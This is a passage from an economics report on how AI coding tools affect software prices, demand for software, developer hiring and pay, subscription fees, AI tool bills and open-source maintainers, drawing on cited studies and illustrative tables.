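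The index for all business software has fallen faster since then. FRED's *Private fixed investment, chained price index* gives 91.1 for the last quarter of 2024 and 87.9 for the third quarter of 2025. FRED's *Gross Private Domestic Investment* shows the index rising at an annual rate of 3.7% in the next quarter and then falling at an annual rate of 11.7%, which would bring it to about 85.9 in early 2026, 5.6% lower than at the end of 2024. If the fall is genuine, output per hour grew about 6% more than money per hour in five quarters.

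AI may be part of the reason, but the index is too erratic to show whether it is. The index fell at an annual rate of 12.0% in the second quarter of 2025 and rose at 7.1% in the third. The cost of building software probably did not change direction so sharply within months.

BEA may also have revised these figures, which predate its annual update of September 30, 2026. That update could revise data from the first quarter of 2021 to the first quarter of 2026 (BEA, *Information on 2026 Annual Updates*). It also replaced the deflator for software that consumers buy, which had been the consumer price index for software and accessories, with a mixture of that index and producer prices for games and hosting services (BEA 2026). BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026) describes no similar change for business software.

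### Software that the figures miss

Free software has no sales revenue for statisticians to deflate. If volunteers write a program and give it away, there are no wages to count either, however many companies use it. Fleming tries to include open-source software and calls it an important source of downward pressure on prices, but adding it barely changes the index. Before counting cloud services, the index falls 6.3% a year for 2015–2021 with open-source software and 6.4% without it. Some hosting companies supply software to win customers and record little revenue for it, so its value appears under hosting.

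The producer price index also leaves out programs that American companies buy from developers in India or eastern Europe, because it covers only software made in the US. Fleming notes that discounts and bundles make prices harder to measure, since the list price can differ from what a customer pays. If a vendor adds an AI assistant to an office suite without changing the fee, customers may be much better off, but the index will reflect the improvement only if BLS counts the assistant as a large change in the product.

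BEA's in-house figures also leave out software written by people who are not programmers, because BEA starts from the wages of programmers and systems analysts. Suppose a store manager at the grocery chain uses a coding agent to build a staff rota program and cancels a $50-a-month subscription to a similar one. The store still has a working rota program, but recorded spending on software falls by $600 a year.

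## How strongly does demand for software respond to lower cost?

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons called it "wholly a confusion of ideas" to expect that using fuel more economically would reduce the amount people burned. *Everyone Gets Jevons Paradox Wrong* (Schmidt, 2026) explains that better engines got more work from each tonne of coal, which made steam power cheaper. Factories that previously could not afford an engine bought one, and total coal use rose. The Jevons paradox is any case where more efficient use of a resource raises total use of it.

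### More software, more spending, more developers

In software development, the scarce resource is developers' time, so the paradox holds if developers produce more per hour and total hours still rise. If prices equal cost, total hours are multiplied by a^(ε−1), as in the agency example, so they rise only if the price elasticity of demand, ε, is above 1. The table shows what happens when output per hour rises by 50% and wages stay the same.

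| Elasticity (illustrative) | Software bought | Spending on software | Developers' hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +22% | −18% | −18% |
| 1 | +50% | No change | No change |
| 2 | +125% | +50% | +50% |

Customers buy more software in every row, so growth in software sales is little guide to jobs. Spending and hours move together in these rows only because wages are the whole cost. If every $100 hour of work also needs $20 of AI tools, a feature that once took ten hours and cost $1,000 but now takes six hours and 40 minutes costs $800. At an elasticity of 1.5, customers buy 40% more features and spend 12% more, but developers work 7% fewer hours. Hours would rise only at an elasticity above about 1.8.

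Real tools cost less than that. The customer-support software firm that doubled its pull requests spent $856 per developer on Claude Code in April 2026. That is about 7% of a month's pay at the average US developer salary of $148,000 given in *The data does not show mass unemployment* (Lemire, 2026). At that share, the threshold is about 1.2, and it rises if AI accounts for a larger share of the cost.

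Whether faster coding takes up more or less of a developer's week depends on how easily one task can substitute for another (the elasticity of substitution between tasks). *The Directions of Technical Change* (2026) presents this result as a Jevons paradox for knowledge work. A developer may therefore spend more of the week coding while the company employs fewer developers.

### Bessen's argument from developer jobs

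The figure of 9.3% annual growth in software output comes from *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* by TPRI's director, James Bessen (2026). Bessen divides real US software output by the number of software developers. Output per developer grew by 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025. Yet the number of developers kept rising and reached a record 2.5 million in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

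Bessen infers that demand is elastic. If each developer produces more and the country still needs more developers, customers' purchases must have grown by more than productivity. Earlier improvements such as automated testing, cloud computing and open-source software helped raise output per developer by 150% between 2003 and 2025, and employment grew throughout. Bessen finds it hard to see why AI tools that add another 50% would have a different effect.

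Bessen uses "elastic" to include the demand that better and entirely new products create, whereas price elasticity covers only the response to lower prices. An agency that cuts its prices may therefore get little response from customers who wanted a better product.

Saying that output grew faster than productivity is the same as saying that employment rose, because output divided by output per developer is the number of developers. Like the growth in output, the rise in employment could reflect falling prices, a demand shift or both. Smartphones, for example, shifted demand by creating a need for mobile apps.

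Bessen's growth rates can't separate the effect of lower prices from growth in demand that would have happened at unchanged prices. Suppose the price of software fell 3.9% a year relative to other prices, the same rate at which output per developer rose. (This is roughly what official figures imply if other prices rose 2% a year.) For each elasticity, the table shows how fast demand at unchanged prices must have grown to produce 9.3% growth in output. It then applies the same numbers to a 50% gain in output per developer, first at the old pace, over about 11 years, and then over two years.

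| Elasticity (illustrative) | Growth in demand at unchanged prices, per year | Developers after a 50% gain in 11 years | Developers after a 50% gain in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.2% | +71% | −6% |
| 1 | 5.2% | +71% | +11% |
| 2 | 1.2% | +71% | +54% |

All three rows fit the past equally well, but they give different results for a sudden productivity gain, because demand that grows for reasons other than lower cost needs time to catch up. Employment could therefore still fall after two decades of growth if AI delivers in two years the gain that earlier tools took 11 years to deliver.

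Errors in the price index affect the estimated elasticity but not the count of developers. The official figures imply an elasticity of at most about 2.3, which assumes that demand would not have grown at all at unchanged prices. If software prices fell by 4.2% a year, as Fleming estimates, the maximum is about 1.8. The count could also overstate the growth in developer jobs. Bessen mentions that the occupation "computer programmer" has been shrinking for decades, and some employers may have just given those workers the title of developer.

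### Jobs since ChatGPT

Lemire, a computer scientist, reports that developers made up a larger share of the US population in 2025 than in 2021, and that their average pay had risen slightly.

Growth in programming jobs has slowed, however. The Decoder's *US programmer job growth nearly halved since ChatGPT launched, Fed study finds* describes a Federal Reserve Board study that used a monthly household survey to track programming-heavy occupations, which employ about 3.7% of US workers. Under Bessen's account, with an elasticity of 2 and the growth rates above, faster productivity growth after 2022 should instead have raised growth in developer jobs from 5.2% to 7.3% a year.

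A weak response to lower prices can't explain the slowdown alone either. By the same arithmetic, even if customers ignored prices completely, job growth would fall to 3.1% a year, which is not quite half. Demand for developers probably also weakened for reasons unrelated to AI.

In *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, Raymond and Dillon (2026) studied 5,414 multinational firms that employ 38% of US programmers and already used GitHub to manage their code. At firms that never adopted GitHub Copilot, the average monthly hiring rate fell from 2.7% to 1.8% of staff between January 2022 and December 2024. They attribute at least half of the drop in technical hiring after 2022 to wider conditions in the industry.

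To isolate the effect of Copilot, the study used the dates on which firms reviewed their GitHub contracts. A large firm has to gather its lawyers, security staff and buyers to adopt a new tool, and a contract review already brings them together. Firms had set these dates before Copilot existed, so an early review was a matter of luck. A year after a review, firms were 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs, and they hired 7.6% fewer technical workers. If the reviews affected hiring only through Copilot, adoption cut technical hiring by 29% at the firms that adopted because of a review, from about 55 hires a quarter to 39.

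The firms did not lay off more people, and their total technical staff did not measurably change, because a few hires make little difference to an average workforce of 8,000. But they hired about 40% fewer junior software engineers, while hiring of experienced ones held steady. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports a similar split across the country, with software job listings up 15%, led by senior and AI-related roles, and employment of young developers down 20%.

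These results suggest that demand did not respond quickly and strongly to cheaper coding, at least inside large firms. If cheaper coding had made many more projects worthwhile within a year, the firms would have hired more developers. But Raymond and Dillon measure individual firms. Rejected candidates may have found work at smaller employers, or adopters may have taken business from competitors that then cut jobs. The data also end in June 2025 and cover autocomplete and chat, which help less than agents.

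### What direct estimates exist

Economists can estimate a price elasticity directly if prices change for reasons unrelated to demand. Such changes are rare in software, and most of the evidence is about consumer products.

Ghose and Sundararajan (2006), in *Evaluating Pricing Strategy Using e-Commerce Data*, collected the prices and sales ranks of 330 boxed programs on Amazon three times a day for most of 2005. Amazon publishes a product's sales rank but not the number of copies sold, so they estimated sales from rank. To do this, they watched the ranks hourly for two weeks, treated each sudden improvement as a purchase, and fitted a curve. They assumed that Amazon did not set its prices in response to demand. If it cut prices when a program was selling badly, the true elasticity is higher than their estimate.

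Better price changes were available for a study of five mobile games. When Apple adjusted its prices in 2021, purchases inside the games changed price on iPhones but not on Android phones. Enache, Friberg and Wiklander compared the two platforms in six European markets to see how the share of players who paid responded.

*Estimating Demand for Mobile Applications in the New Economy* uses a statistical model of how people choose among apps in the competing Apple and Google stores. According to the model, developers of paid apps would earn the most by halving their prices. This implies that demand was elastic at existing prices, and that the elasticity would fall to 1 at about half price, where further cuts stop adding revenue.

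There appears to be no direct estimate of how demand for business subscriptions, which bring in much of the industry's revenue, responds to price. The nearest stand-in is rented computing power, which companies also buy online and pay for as they use it. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) gathers three estimates for it.

| What customers bought | Price elasticity |
|---|---|
| Boxed Adobe Photoshop and Premiere bundle, 2005 | 1.8 (range 1.1–2.6) |
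| Boxed Microsoft Office Professional, 2005 | 1.6 (range 0.6–2.5) |
| Purchases inside five mobile games, 2021 | 1 to 4 |
| Cloud computing, 2013 | 1.2 |
| Cloud computing, two later studies | About 0.5, and 0.63–0.94 |
| Business software subscriptions | No direct estimate |
| Custom software | No direct estimate |

The ranges for boxed software come from the margins of error that Ghose and Sundararajan report, and the range for Office includes values below 1, where demand is inelastic. The cloud figures drop below 1 as the market matures, which would fit a market nearing saturation. But the studies used different methods and covered different customers, so the drop may not be real.

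The consumer estimates are also limited because they measure how many more people buy one product when only its price falls, and many of those buyers come from a rival. AI coding tools lower costs for all makers at once. If one maker of appointment software cuts its fee by 10%, it may win 20% more dental practices, but if every maker does the same, hardly any new practices appear because those that need the software already have it. For products that compete with each other, the elasticity of the whole market is lower than that of any one product, so estimates between 1 and 4 are compatible with a market elasticity below 1.

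Based on the Amazon data, a 1% price cut to the Adobe bundle alone would raise its sales by about 1.8%. If the prices of its separate components and of copies from other sellers also fell by 1%, sales of the bundle would rise by only about 1.4%. The increase would be smaller still if the prices of rival programs fell too. The same calculation for Microsoft Office gives the implausible result that cutting the prices of the Professional and Standard versions together would reduce sales of Professional, which suggests that the Office estimates are too imprecise to rely on.

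Lower prices also don't always increase use. In the mobile games, more players paid after a price cut, but people did not play more overall.

Custom software is harder to study because every job is different, which leaves no common unit to price. The available evidence concerns shifts in demand. Malo and colleagues cite research that found weaker demand for freelance work that is easy to automate than for work that needs manual skills. Some customers may now use AI to do the easily automated work themselves.

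An agency can measure how its own customers respond to price by quoting different prices at random. Suppose that 20 of 100 enquirers accept a quote of $10,000 and 30 of another 100 accept a quote of $8,000 for similar work. The elasticity is about 1.8. Like the Amazon estimates, this figure would include customers won from other agencies, so it would overstate the response once rivals cut their prices too.

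### Cloth, steel and cars

The price elasticity of demand for software may also change as software gets cheaper, as elasticities did in three older industries. Each began a long period of growth when a new method cut the labour needed per unit. Bessen (2019) estimated the elasticity at the beginning and end of each industry's history.

| Product | New method in the US | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
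|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | Power loom, 1814 | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | Bessemer process, 1856 | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | Ford's assembly line, 1913 | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

Employment in each industry grew for decades while output per hour rose sharply, then fell while output per hour kept rising. Primary steel employed over 500,000 production workers in 1958 and 100,000 in 2011. Imports took some of these jobs, but Bessen's model tracks the long rise and fall using mainly productivity, prices and incomes. Bessen calls the elasticities very rough, since they come from fitting one smooth curve to more than a century of data.

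A simple version of Bessen's model, in which customers have many uses for a product, shows where the turning point comes from. Suppose customers could buy 1,000 software features, with values spread evenly between $0 and $1,000, and they buy every feature worth more than its price. An hour of work costs $100, and each feature's price equals the cost of building it. At a price of P dollars, the elasticity of demand is then P ÷ (1,000 − P).

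| Price per feature (illustrative) | Hours per feature | Features bought | Total hours | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $800 | 8 | 200 | 1,600 | 4 |
| $500 | 5 | 500 | 2,500 | 1 |
| $200 | 2 | 800 | 1,600 | 0.25 |
| $100 | 1 | 900 | 900 | 0.11 |

Total hours rise by 56% as the price falls from $800 to $500. They return to their original level as the price falls from $500 to $200, even though customers buy 60% more features. Someone who saw only the first price drop would conclude that productivity creates jobs. Bessen proves that the elasticity also falls from above 1 to below 1 for several other common distributions of customer values, including the bell curve.

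Farming shows what happens when an industry starts near the end of that path. Between the mid-nineteenth century and 1900–1910, labour productivity in American corn, oats and wheat grew by 2.3–2.6% a year, close to the 3% of cotton textiles and steel. Agriculture's share of employment fell, while the textile and steel industries hired rapidly. Most families already had enough to eat but not all the cloth they could use, and people spend a smaller share of their income on food as they get richer. Since cloth is also a necessity, Bessen attributes the difference to how much demand remained unmet at the going price rather than to any fixed property of the product.

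Demand for software could take longer to become saturated if new uses keep appearing. A new kind of device can add thousands of valuable features to the list, which moves the market back towards the top of the table. But cloth also gained uses beyond clothing, and demand for it was still satiated by the middle of the twentieth century. In 2019 Bessen limited his forecast for AI to the following 10 or 20 years because markets might become saturated after that.

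### Unbuilt projects or too few ideas?

In *Giving more tools to software engineers* (2020), the engineer Erik Bernhardsson argued that demand for software still responds strongly to lower cost. He divides the world into things that have great software, mediocre software or none, and says cost is the main reason for the last two. A project that isn't worth 1,000 hours of work may well be worth 100. At many companies, staff pass spreadsheets around and paste in new data every morning because no engineer has time to build something better. Bernhardsson sees these makeshift systems as evidence of unmet demand, and expects more software, more engineers and higher pay for at least a few decades. He contrasts this with nappy factories, some of which close when output rises by 10% because babies don't need more nappies.

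Figures for mobile apps show how lower costs could make such projects profitable. The American Marketing Association's *App Popularity* (2018) put the average investment in an app at $140,000 and average monthly revenue at $3,200 to $8,100, so an app needed 17 to 44 months to earn back its cost. If AI halved the investment, it would need 9 to 22 months. An app that earns $3,200 a month for two years would lose money at the old cost and make a small profit at the new one. This assumes that revenue per app stays the same as more apps appear, which is doubtful, since *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* found many more new apps but no rise in their total use.

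Schmidt, who coaches chief technology officers, accepts that cheaper code leads to much more software but denies that it leads to more developers. In Jevons's time, every new steam engine needed someone to run it, so engines, coal use and jobs grew together. Schmidt argues that AI lets software grow without more developers, since a restaurant owner with an unusual supply problem can now describe it to a coding agent without hiring anyone. Schmidt adds that many companies are short of good ideas rather than people to build them, so their developers would run out of worthwhile work. The evidence is mostly personal: a freelancer who runs six projects at once, and the newsletter tool, coaching software and other utilities that Schmidt built for a single user.

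The two disagree more about who will write software and whether anyone will pay for it than about how much there will be. Survey evidence gives Schmidt some support on whether anyone will pay. Malo and colleagues report a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, conducted in May and June 2026, in which 32% said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build the functions with coding agents. They also found that purchased software's share of US software investment had risen, so the skipped purchases were not yet large enough to show in the totals.

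Bernhardsson's argument depends on how far the whole cost of a program falls, and writing the code is only part of that cost. Malo and colleagues also count checking that it works, moving data into it, hosting, maintenance and the expected cost of failures. If writing is 40% of the total and AI halves that part, the program costs 20% less. At an elasticity of 2, customers would then want 56% more software, compared with four times as much if the whole cost had halved. People may therefore keep using the makeshift spreadsheets even when code costs less to write, because someone would still have to look after whatever replaced them.

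Several observations could show which account is closer to the truth.

| What to observe | If many unbuilt projects are now worth building | If firms lack ideas or customers lack attention |
|---|---|---|
| Project lists at firms that use agents | Managers keep adding projects that people go on to use | Teams finish the valuable projects and fill the time with minor ones |
| Small businesses that had no custom software | They hire agencies or developers | They build their own tools or keep their subscriptions |
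| Total use of new software | Rises with the number of releases | Stays flat |
| Hiring of developers two or three years after a firm adopts agents | Recovers and passes its old level | Stays low, including for experienced staff |

The last row is the most informative for jobs, and researchers can already study it. Raymond and Dillon note that software vendors routinely sell new products through existing contracts with fixed review dates, so the method they used for Copilot would also work for coding agents. For junior engineers, their first-year result fits the right-hand column better, but firms need time to find, approve and hire for new projects. If hiring at the early adopters has not recovered by 2027 or 2028, slow adjustment will be a much weaker explanation.

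## Who keeps the saving when software is cheaper to build?

A feature that takes ten hours of work at $100 an hour costs $1,000 to build. If AI tools cut the work to five hours, someone gains the $500. Customers gain any cut in price, the AI supplier gains its fee, developers gain any rise in pay, and the owners of the business keep what remains as profit. For a single feature, the shares always add up:

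hours saved × old cost of an hour = cut in price + AI fee + (hours still worked × rise in hourly pay) + rise in profit

| Illustrative situation | New price | Customer gains | AI supplier gains | Developers gain | Owners gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed-price contract is still running | $1,000 | $0 | $25 | $0 | $475 |
| Rivals have the same tools | $525 | $475 | $25 | $0 | $0 |
| As above, and scarce developers now cost $120 an hour | $625 | $375 | $25 | $100 | $0 |
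| Rivals have the same tools, and the tools are expensive | $650 | $350 | $150 | $0 | $0 |

Rival firms have no column because they receive none of this agency's saving, but they limit how much of it the owners can keep.

### Customers

Consumer surplus is the difference between the most a buyer would pay and the price. Suppose three restaurants would pay up to $5,000, $3,500 and $2,000 for a booking site. At $3,000, the first two buy, with surpluses of $2,000 and $500. At $1,500, all three buy, and total surplus rises from $2,500 to $6,000. The first two restaurants save $1,500 each, which accounts for $3,000 of the increase. The other $500 goes to the third, which previously did without a site.

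How soon customers gain depends on how they pay. As with the restaurant's booking site, an hourly bill falls at once, while a fixed price stays the same until the next quote. A subscription fee need not fall when development costs do. Suppose 1,000 practices pay $300 a month for the dental software, so the company earns $300,000. At $250 it would have 1,100 subscribers and earn $275,000, and at $350 it would have 800 and earn $280,000. Of these prices, $300 is the best whether development costs $150,000 a month or $75,000. Subscribers gain only if the vendor adds features at the same fee or competition pushes the fee down.

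Subscription fees have been rising. Vertice's *SaaS inflation rate* (2026) puts price increases for SaaS (software as a service, which customers rent) at 16.4% in June 2026, 12.7% in August and 14.3% in early data for September. SaaStr's *The Great Price Surge of 2025* gave 8.7% for the year before. In a survey reported in Zylo's *Cost Optimization*, 79% of IT leaders had faced a price increase at renewal in the past 12 months. Vertice and Zylo both sell help with controlling software spending, so they benefit when customers worry about prices, and Vertice's figures cover only spending it manages.

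These increases are hard to reconcile with the official US price index for business software, which fell by about 5.6% between the end of 2024 and early 2026. The official index also covers custom and in-house software and adjusts for quality improvements, while Vertice compares what customers pay. If vendors used cheaper development to improve their programs, subscription prices could rise while the price per unit of functionality fell.

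Higher fees may explain much of the industry's growth. Gartner, a research and advisory company, expects worldwide software spending to rise by 15.5% in 2026 to $1.47 trillion, according to Brandsit's *SaaS prices under pressure. How companies are negotiating contract renewals*. If all software prices rose by 13%, customers would be buying only about 2% more software. This is a rough calculation, because Gartner's total includes much more than subscriptions.

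Listed companies' results show a similar pattern. Foley & Lardner's *A note to clients on the Q2 numbers*, using data that the investment bank Jefferies compiled in August 2026, reports that the median software company's revenue was growing by a low-teens percentage and its free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, was 22% of revenue. If the median company also raised prices at Vertice's rate, it sold little more software than a year earlier. Growth varied widely, though. Forrester's *2026 H1 Enterprise Software Earnings Reveal A New Vendor Power Play* reports that ServiceNow's subscription revenue grew by about 19%, while growth in Salesforce's core business slowed to single digits.

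Gross margins don't show that vendors are keeping a saving from AI. PitchBook's *Q4 2025 Enterprise SaaS Public Comp Sheet and Valuation Guide* found that the median was rising in late 2025, but gross margin counts only the cost of delivering the service, such as hosting and support. It leaves out most developers' pay, so cheaper coding barely affects it. Investors seem to doubt that vendors will keep such a saving for long. Meritech (2026) found that 63% of listed software companies were worth less than five times their expected revenue for the next year, and cites slow growth and concern about AI.

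Cheaper development may give customers bargaining power even if they keep their current vendor. Suppose a chain of dental clinics pays $30,000 a year for its software and could build and run a replacement for $20,000 a year, plus $15,000 to move its data. Over three years, the replacement would average $25,000 a year including the move, so the chain can refuse to pay its vendor more than that. Malo and colleagues expect this pressure on prices to appear before vendors lose sales. They found little sign of switching. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, only 18.6% of developers who build in-house software said they were replacing a paid vendor.

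Vendors are also changing contracts to protect their revenue. Forrester argues that they rewrite the terms while customers are installing the software, rather than during negotiations. A customer that has already moved its data and trained its staff has less power to object.

### Rivals

Cheaper development makes room for more competitors. Suppose dental practices spend $10 million a year on appointment software, competing firms share that revenue equally, and each program costs $2 million a year to develop. The market can support five firms. If AI halves the cost, it can support ten, each with $1 million in revenue. The firms still spend $10 million on development in total, so they earn the same per hour of work as before, and the saving pays for five more programs. Practices get more choice, and lower fees if the new firms compete on price.

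Malo and colleagues looked for such entrants by searching for open-source alternatives to 12 commercial products, including Photoshop, Notion and Postman (a tool for testing connections between programs). They found up to 575 alternatives, 191 of which had appeared since February 2025. The true number is probably lower because the search relied partly on keywords. In the most striking case, a group of developers using AI agents published 12 applications modelled on programs such as Photoshop, Word and AutoCAD. The code reached 2.6 million lines within 12 days. According to the group's own roadmaps, the typical application is 50% ready for real work.

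Winning customers is harder than writing the code. Malo and colleagues counted installations through Homebrew, a tool for installing programs on Macs. AppFlowy, an open-source alternative to Notion, reached only 2.4% as many installations as Notion. Bruno, an alternative to Postman, reached 54% as many as Postman, but Postman's installations also rose, and Bruno is older than ChatGPT. Established vendors still have support staff, sales teams and connections to other systems, which a newcomer can't copy by looking at the software.

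Existing rivals can force each other to spend the saving even without new entrants. Suppose two vendors each earn $300,000 a month and spend $150,000 of it on development. With AI, each can build the same features for $75,000 and keep the difference, or still spend $150,000 and build twice as many. If only one builds more, it takes $100,000 of monthly revenue from the other.

| Vendor A's monthly profit (illustrative) | Vendor B keeps the saving | Vendor B builds more features |
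|---|---|---|
| Vendor A keeps the saving | $225,000 | $125,000 |
| Vendor A builds more features | $250,000 | $150,000 |

Whatever B does, A earns $25,000 more by building, and B faces the same choice. So both build, and each earns $150,000, as they did before AI. Their customers get twice as many features for the same fee, though this may be worth little if the extra features are minor.

The race depends on customers being willing to switch. If a vendor that built more features took only $50,000 in revenue from its rival, both vendors would do better to keep the saving, because the extra features would cost $75,000. Vendors whose customers would find it expensive to switch, such as those that sell systems for running a whole company, have more freedom to keep the saving.

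The first firm to add a feature gains from it until rivals copy it, and AI also helps them copy it sooner. If a feature costs $80,000 to build and brings in $20,000 a month for the six months before rivals catch up, the firm makes a profit of $40,000. If AI halves both the cost and the time to copy, the profit falls to $20,000, and the firm has to invent twice as many features to earn the same total. Copying may speed up more than inventing, because an agent can work from a finished product. If rivals caught up in two months, the feature would bring in $40,000, which would cover the cost of building it but leave no profit.

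### Owners

Owners gain directly when their company produces the same software with fewer paid hours. The best evidence on whether companies do this comes from Raymond and Dillon's study of 5,414 firms, which found that technical hiring fell by 29% at firms that adopted GitHub Copilot because of a contract review. That estimate is imprecise, with a range from a 61% fall to a 9% rise. The comparison behind it is firmer: technical hiring was 7.6% lower at reviewed firms than at those still waiting for review, a statistically significant difference.

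Reviewed firms also advertised 14% fewer technical jobs, and the advertisements stayed open no longer than before. This suggests the firms wanted fewer technical workers, not that they struggled to find them. They hired as many accountants as before, so a general hiring freeze probably doesn't explain the drop.

Existing staff mostly stayed. Technical headcount was 1.6% lower after a year, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The average firm employs 823 technical workers and hires about 18 a month, so a 7.6% fall in hiring means about 16 fewer hires in a year, or 2% of the technical workforce. This is consistent with Chen and Stratton's estimate that agents have a near-zero effect on total employment.

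If headcount barely changes, hours probably barely change either, so money per hour can rise noticeably in the first year only if revenue rises. The owners' gain from fewer hours builds up slowly, as people leave and nobody replaces them. At the firms that adopted because of a review, the estimate of 29% means about 16 fewer hires a quarter. A full year at that rate would leave the technical staff about 8% smaller and, if revenue did not change, money per hour about 8% higher. The actual gain in the first year was probably smaller, because hiring began to fall only about five months after the review.

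The 64 unfilled jobs would save at most about $9.5 million a year at the average US developer's salary of $148,000, and probably less, since most of them were junior. Firms that kept their staff could also have gained by building more, but Raymond and Dillon did not observe how much software the firms produced or what it earned.

### AI suppliers

Fees for coding tools were small in 2025. In a poll of 275 engineering leaders reported in DX's *How are engineering leaders approaching 2026 AI tooling budgets?*, 38.4% said they spent $101–500 per developer per year. Bills have risen fast since then. *A coding assistant now bills $13 a day per programmer* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the daily charge for Claude Code at large companies has risen to that amount from about $6 some months earlier.

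| Date | Whose bill | Monthly bill per developer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 38% of engineering leaders | $8–42 | DX |
| August 2025 | Typical user at the median company | $5 | Jellyfish |
| May 2026 | Typical user at the median company | $81 | Jellyfish |
| May 2026 | Average of all users | $248 | Jellyfish |
| May 2026 | The heaviest 1% of users | At least $2,452 | Jellyfish |
| June 2026 | Nearly a quarter of technology leaders | $200–500 | Gartner, in Jellyfish |
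| October 2026 | Claude Code users at large companies | About $270, over 21 working days | Rojas |

Bills rise with use because suppliers increasingly charge by the token, a small chunk of text that a model reads or writes. An agent rereads much of a program before each change, so long tasks use many tokens. GitHub moved all its Copilot plans to usage-based charges on June 1, 2026. A bill can also rise even if the advertised price stays the same. Jellyfish found that the same work cost 40% more with Anthropic's Opus 4.7 than with Opus 4.6, because the newer model splits text into more tokens.

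Spending varies widely around the average. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* quotes a developer at a games studio that considered $200 a month too expensive, and another whose employer was spending hundreds of dollars a day on each of its heaviest users. SemiAnalysis' *Tokenbudgeting Our Conversations* estimates that the top tenth of customers provide most of the suppliers' revenue.

Gartner (2026) forecasts that AI coding costs will pass the average developer's salary by 2028. It expects suppliers to raise prices to cover their investment, and light users to become regular ones. To reach a salary of $148,000, the average bill that Jellyfish measured would have to rise about fiftyfold. The typical bill rose sixteenfold in ten months, but from only $5, and companies are more likely to set limits as their bills grow.

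Competition among model suppliers, however, helps buyers keep more of the saving. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked model versions sold through OpenRouter, a marketplace where buyers can switch models by changing one line of text. A leading version's share of revenue halved within about twelve weeks of its launch period, and newer models from other companies took four-fifths of the lost share. Suppliers rarely cut the price of an existing model, but better models kept arriving at similar prices, so the price of a given level of quality fell by about 70% a year. Large companies with negotiated contracts don't buy through OpenRouter and probably switch more slowly.

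Bills can rise while prices fall because developers give AI models more work and move to better models, as in the Jevons paradox. Suppliers collect more in fees, but they have to keep spending on new models to hold their market share.

The AI fee is only one of the costs a buyer has to subtract from the saving. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) also counts the time developers spend writing detailed instructions (45–90 minutes for a medium-sized feature), checking suggestions (4.3 minutes each) and repairing defects that AI introduced. Suppose a feature used to take 20 hours at $100 an hour. With AI, writing and testing takes 9 hours, but the developer also spends 1 hour on instructions, 2 hours checking about 28 suggestions and 1 hour on repairs. The total is now 13 hours, which saves $700 before the AI bill, compared with $1,100 if only writing and testing are counted. A developer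 who works 160 hours a month finishes about 12.3 such features, so the bill affects the saving as follows.

| AI bill per month | AI bill per feature | Net saving per feature (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| $81 | $7 | $693 |
| $248 | $20 | $680 |
| $2,452 | $199 | $501 |
| $12,500 | $1,016 | –$316 |

The highest bill is close to what Jellyfish's single heaviest user spent in spring 2026. At average bills, the extra human work costs $400 per feature and the AI only $20, so better instructions and quicker checks would save more than a cheaper tool. The table assumes that every developer works at the same speed, but those with large bills may be finishing much more. The developer with the $12,500 bill would break even if a feature took about 11.2 hours in total instead of 13.

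### Developers

A salaried developer who finishes work faster does not automatically earn more. Pay rises if employers compete for people who use the tools well, and falls if there are more job seekers than jobs. Lemire found a slight rise in average developer pay, which suggests that AI has not yet had a large effect in either direction.

However, average pay can rise without anyone getting a raise. Suppose a team has six senior developers earning $180,000 each and four juniors earning $100,000 each, for an average of $148,000. If two juniors leave and the company doesn't replace them, the average rises to $160,000. Raymond and Dillon found that firms cut junior hiring in this way, so average pay could overstate how well developers are doing.

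Their study did not measure wages, but it gives two reasons why employers might be able to hold down pay. When many firms advertise fewer jobs, employed developers find it harder to get a better offer elsewhere, so they have less power to negotiate a raise. Firms also became choosier. Three to four quarters after a review, newly hired experienced software engineers had about 1.3 more years since their first degree, and the share with a graduate degree was 4.7 percentage points higher. The wage for a given level of experience fell if employers paid these recruits no more than earlier ones, but experienced developers kept some of the saving if employers paid them more.

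Changes in market prices affect freelancers sooner than employees, because freelancers negotiate every job. Malo and colleagues report that Fiverr, an online marketplace for freelance work, had 21.9% fewer active buyers in its latest quarter than a year earlier, and its marketplace revenue fell by 15.5%. Average spending per buyer rose. Fiverr's managers blamed AI for part of the decline in work that is easy to automate. At Upwork, a similar marketplace, the number of clients fell by 4.1% and the value of work by 3.6%. Both sites cover many trades besides software, so these figures are only indirect evidence of what has happened to freelance developers.

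### Open-source maintainers

Open-source developers and maintainers give their software away, so they can't gain by keeping the price up. Many instead earn money from the attention their projects attract. Someone who reads the documentation may hire the maintainer as a consultant, buy a paid add-on or offer them a job. But a coding agent can choose and install the same package without its user visiting the project's website.

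Tailwind, a free toolkit for designing web pages, is an example of this problem. Its creator, quoted in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026), says that visits to the documentation have fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%, although more people use the toolkit than ever.

Koren and colleagues built a model of how this could affect the supply of free software. Developers pay to create a package before they know how good it will be, then publish it if the expected reward covers the cost of packaging and maintenance. The reward depends on the number of direct users. If a share v of users work through an AI agent, the reward per user becomes

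new reward = old reward × (1 − v)

AI also makes development cheaper, because developers build new software from existing packages and agents make those packages easier to use. The outcome depends on which effect is stronger. The table shows the results of the model's formulas with v at 70% and Koren and colleagues' preferred values for the other quantities.

| Change from a world without AI agents | Agents help developers, but users still visit projects | 70% of users also work through agents |
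|---|---|---|
| Reward per user | None | –70% |
| Packages started | +16% | –74% |
| Packages published | None | –70% |
| Benefit to users | +5% | –36% |

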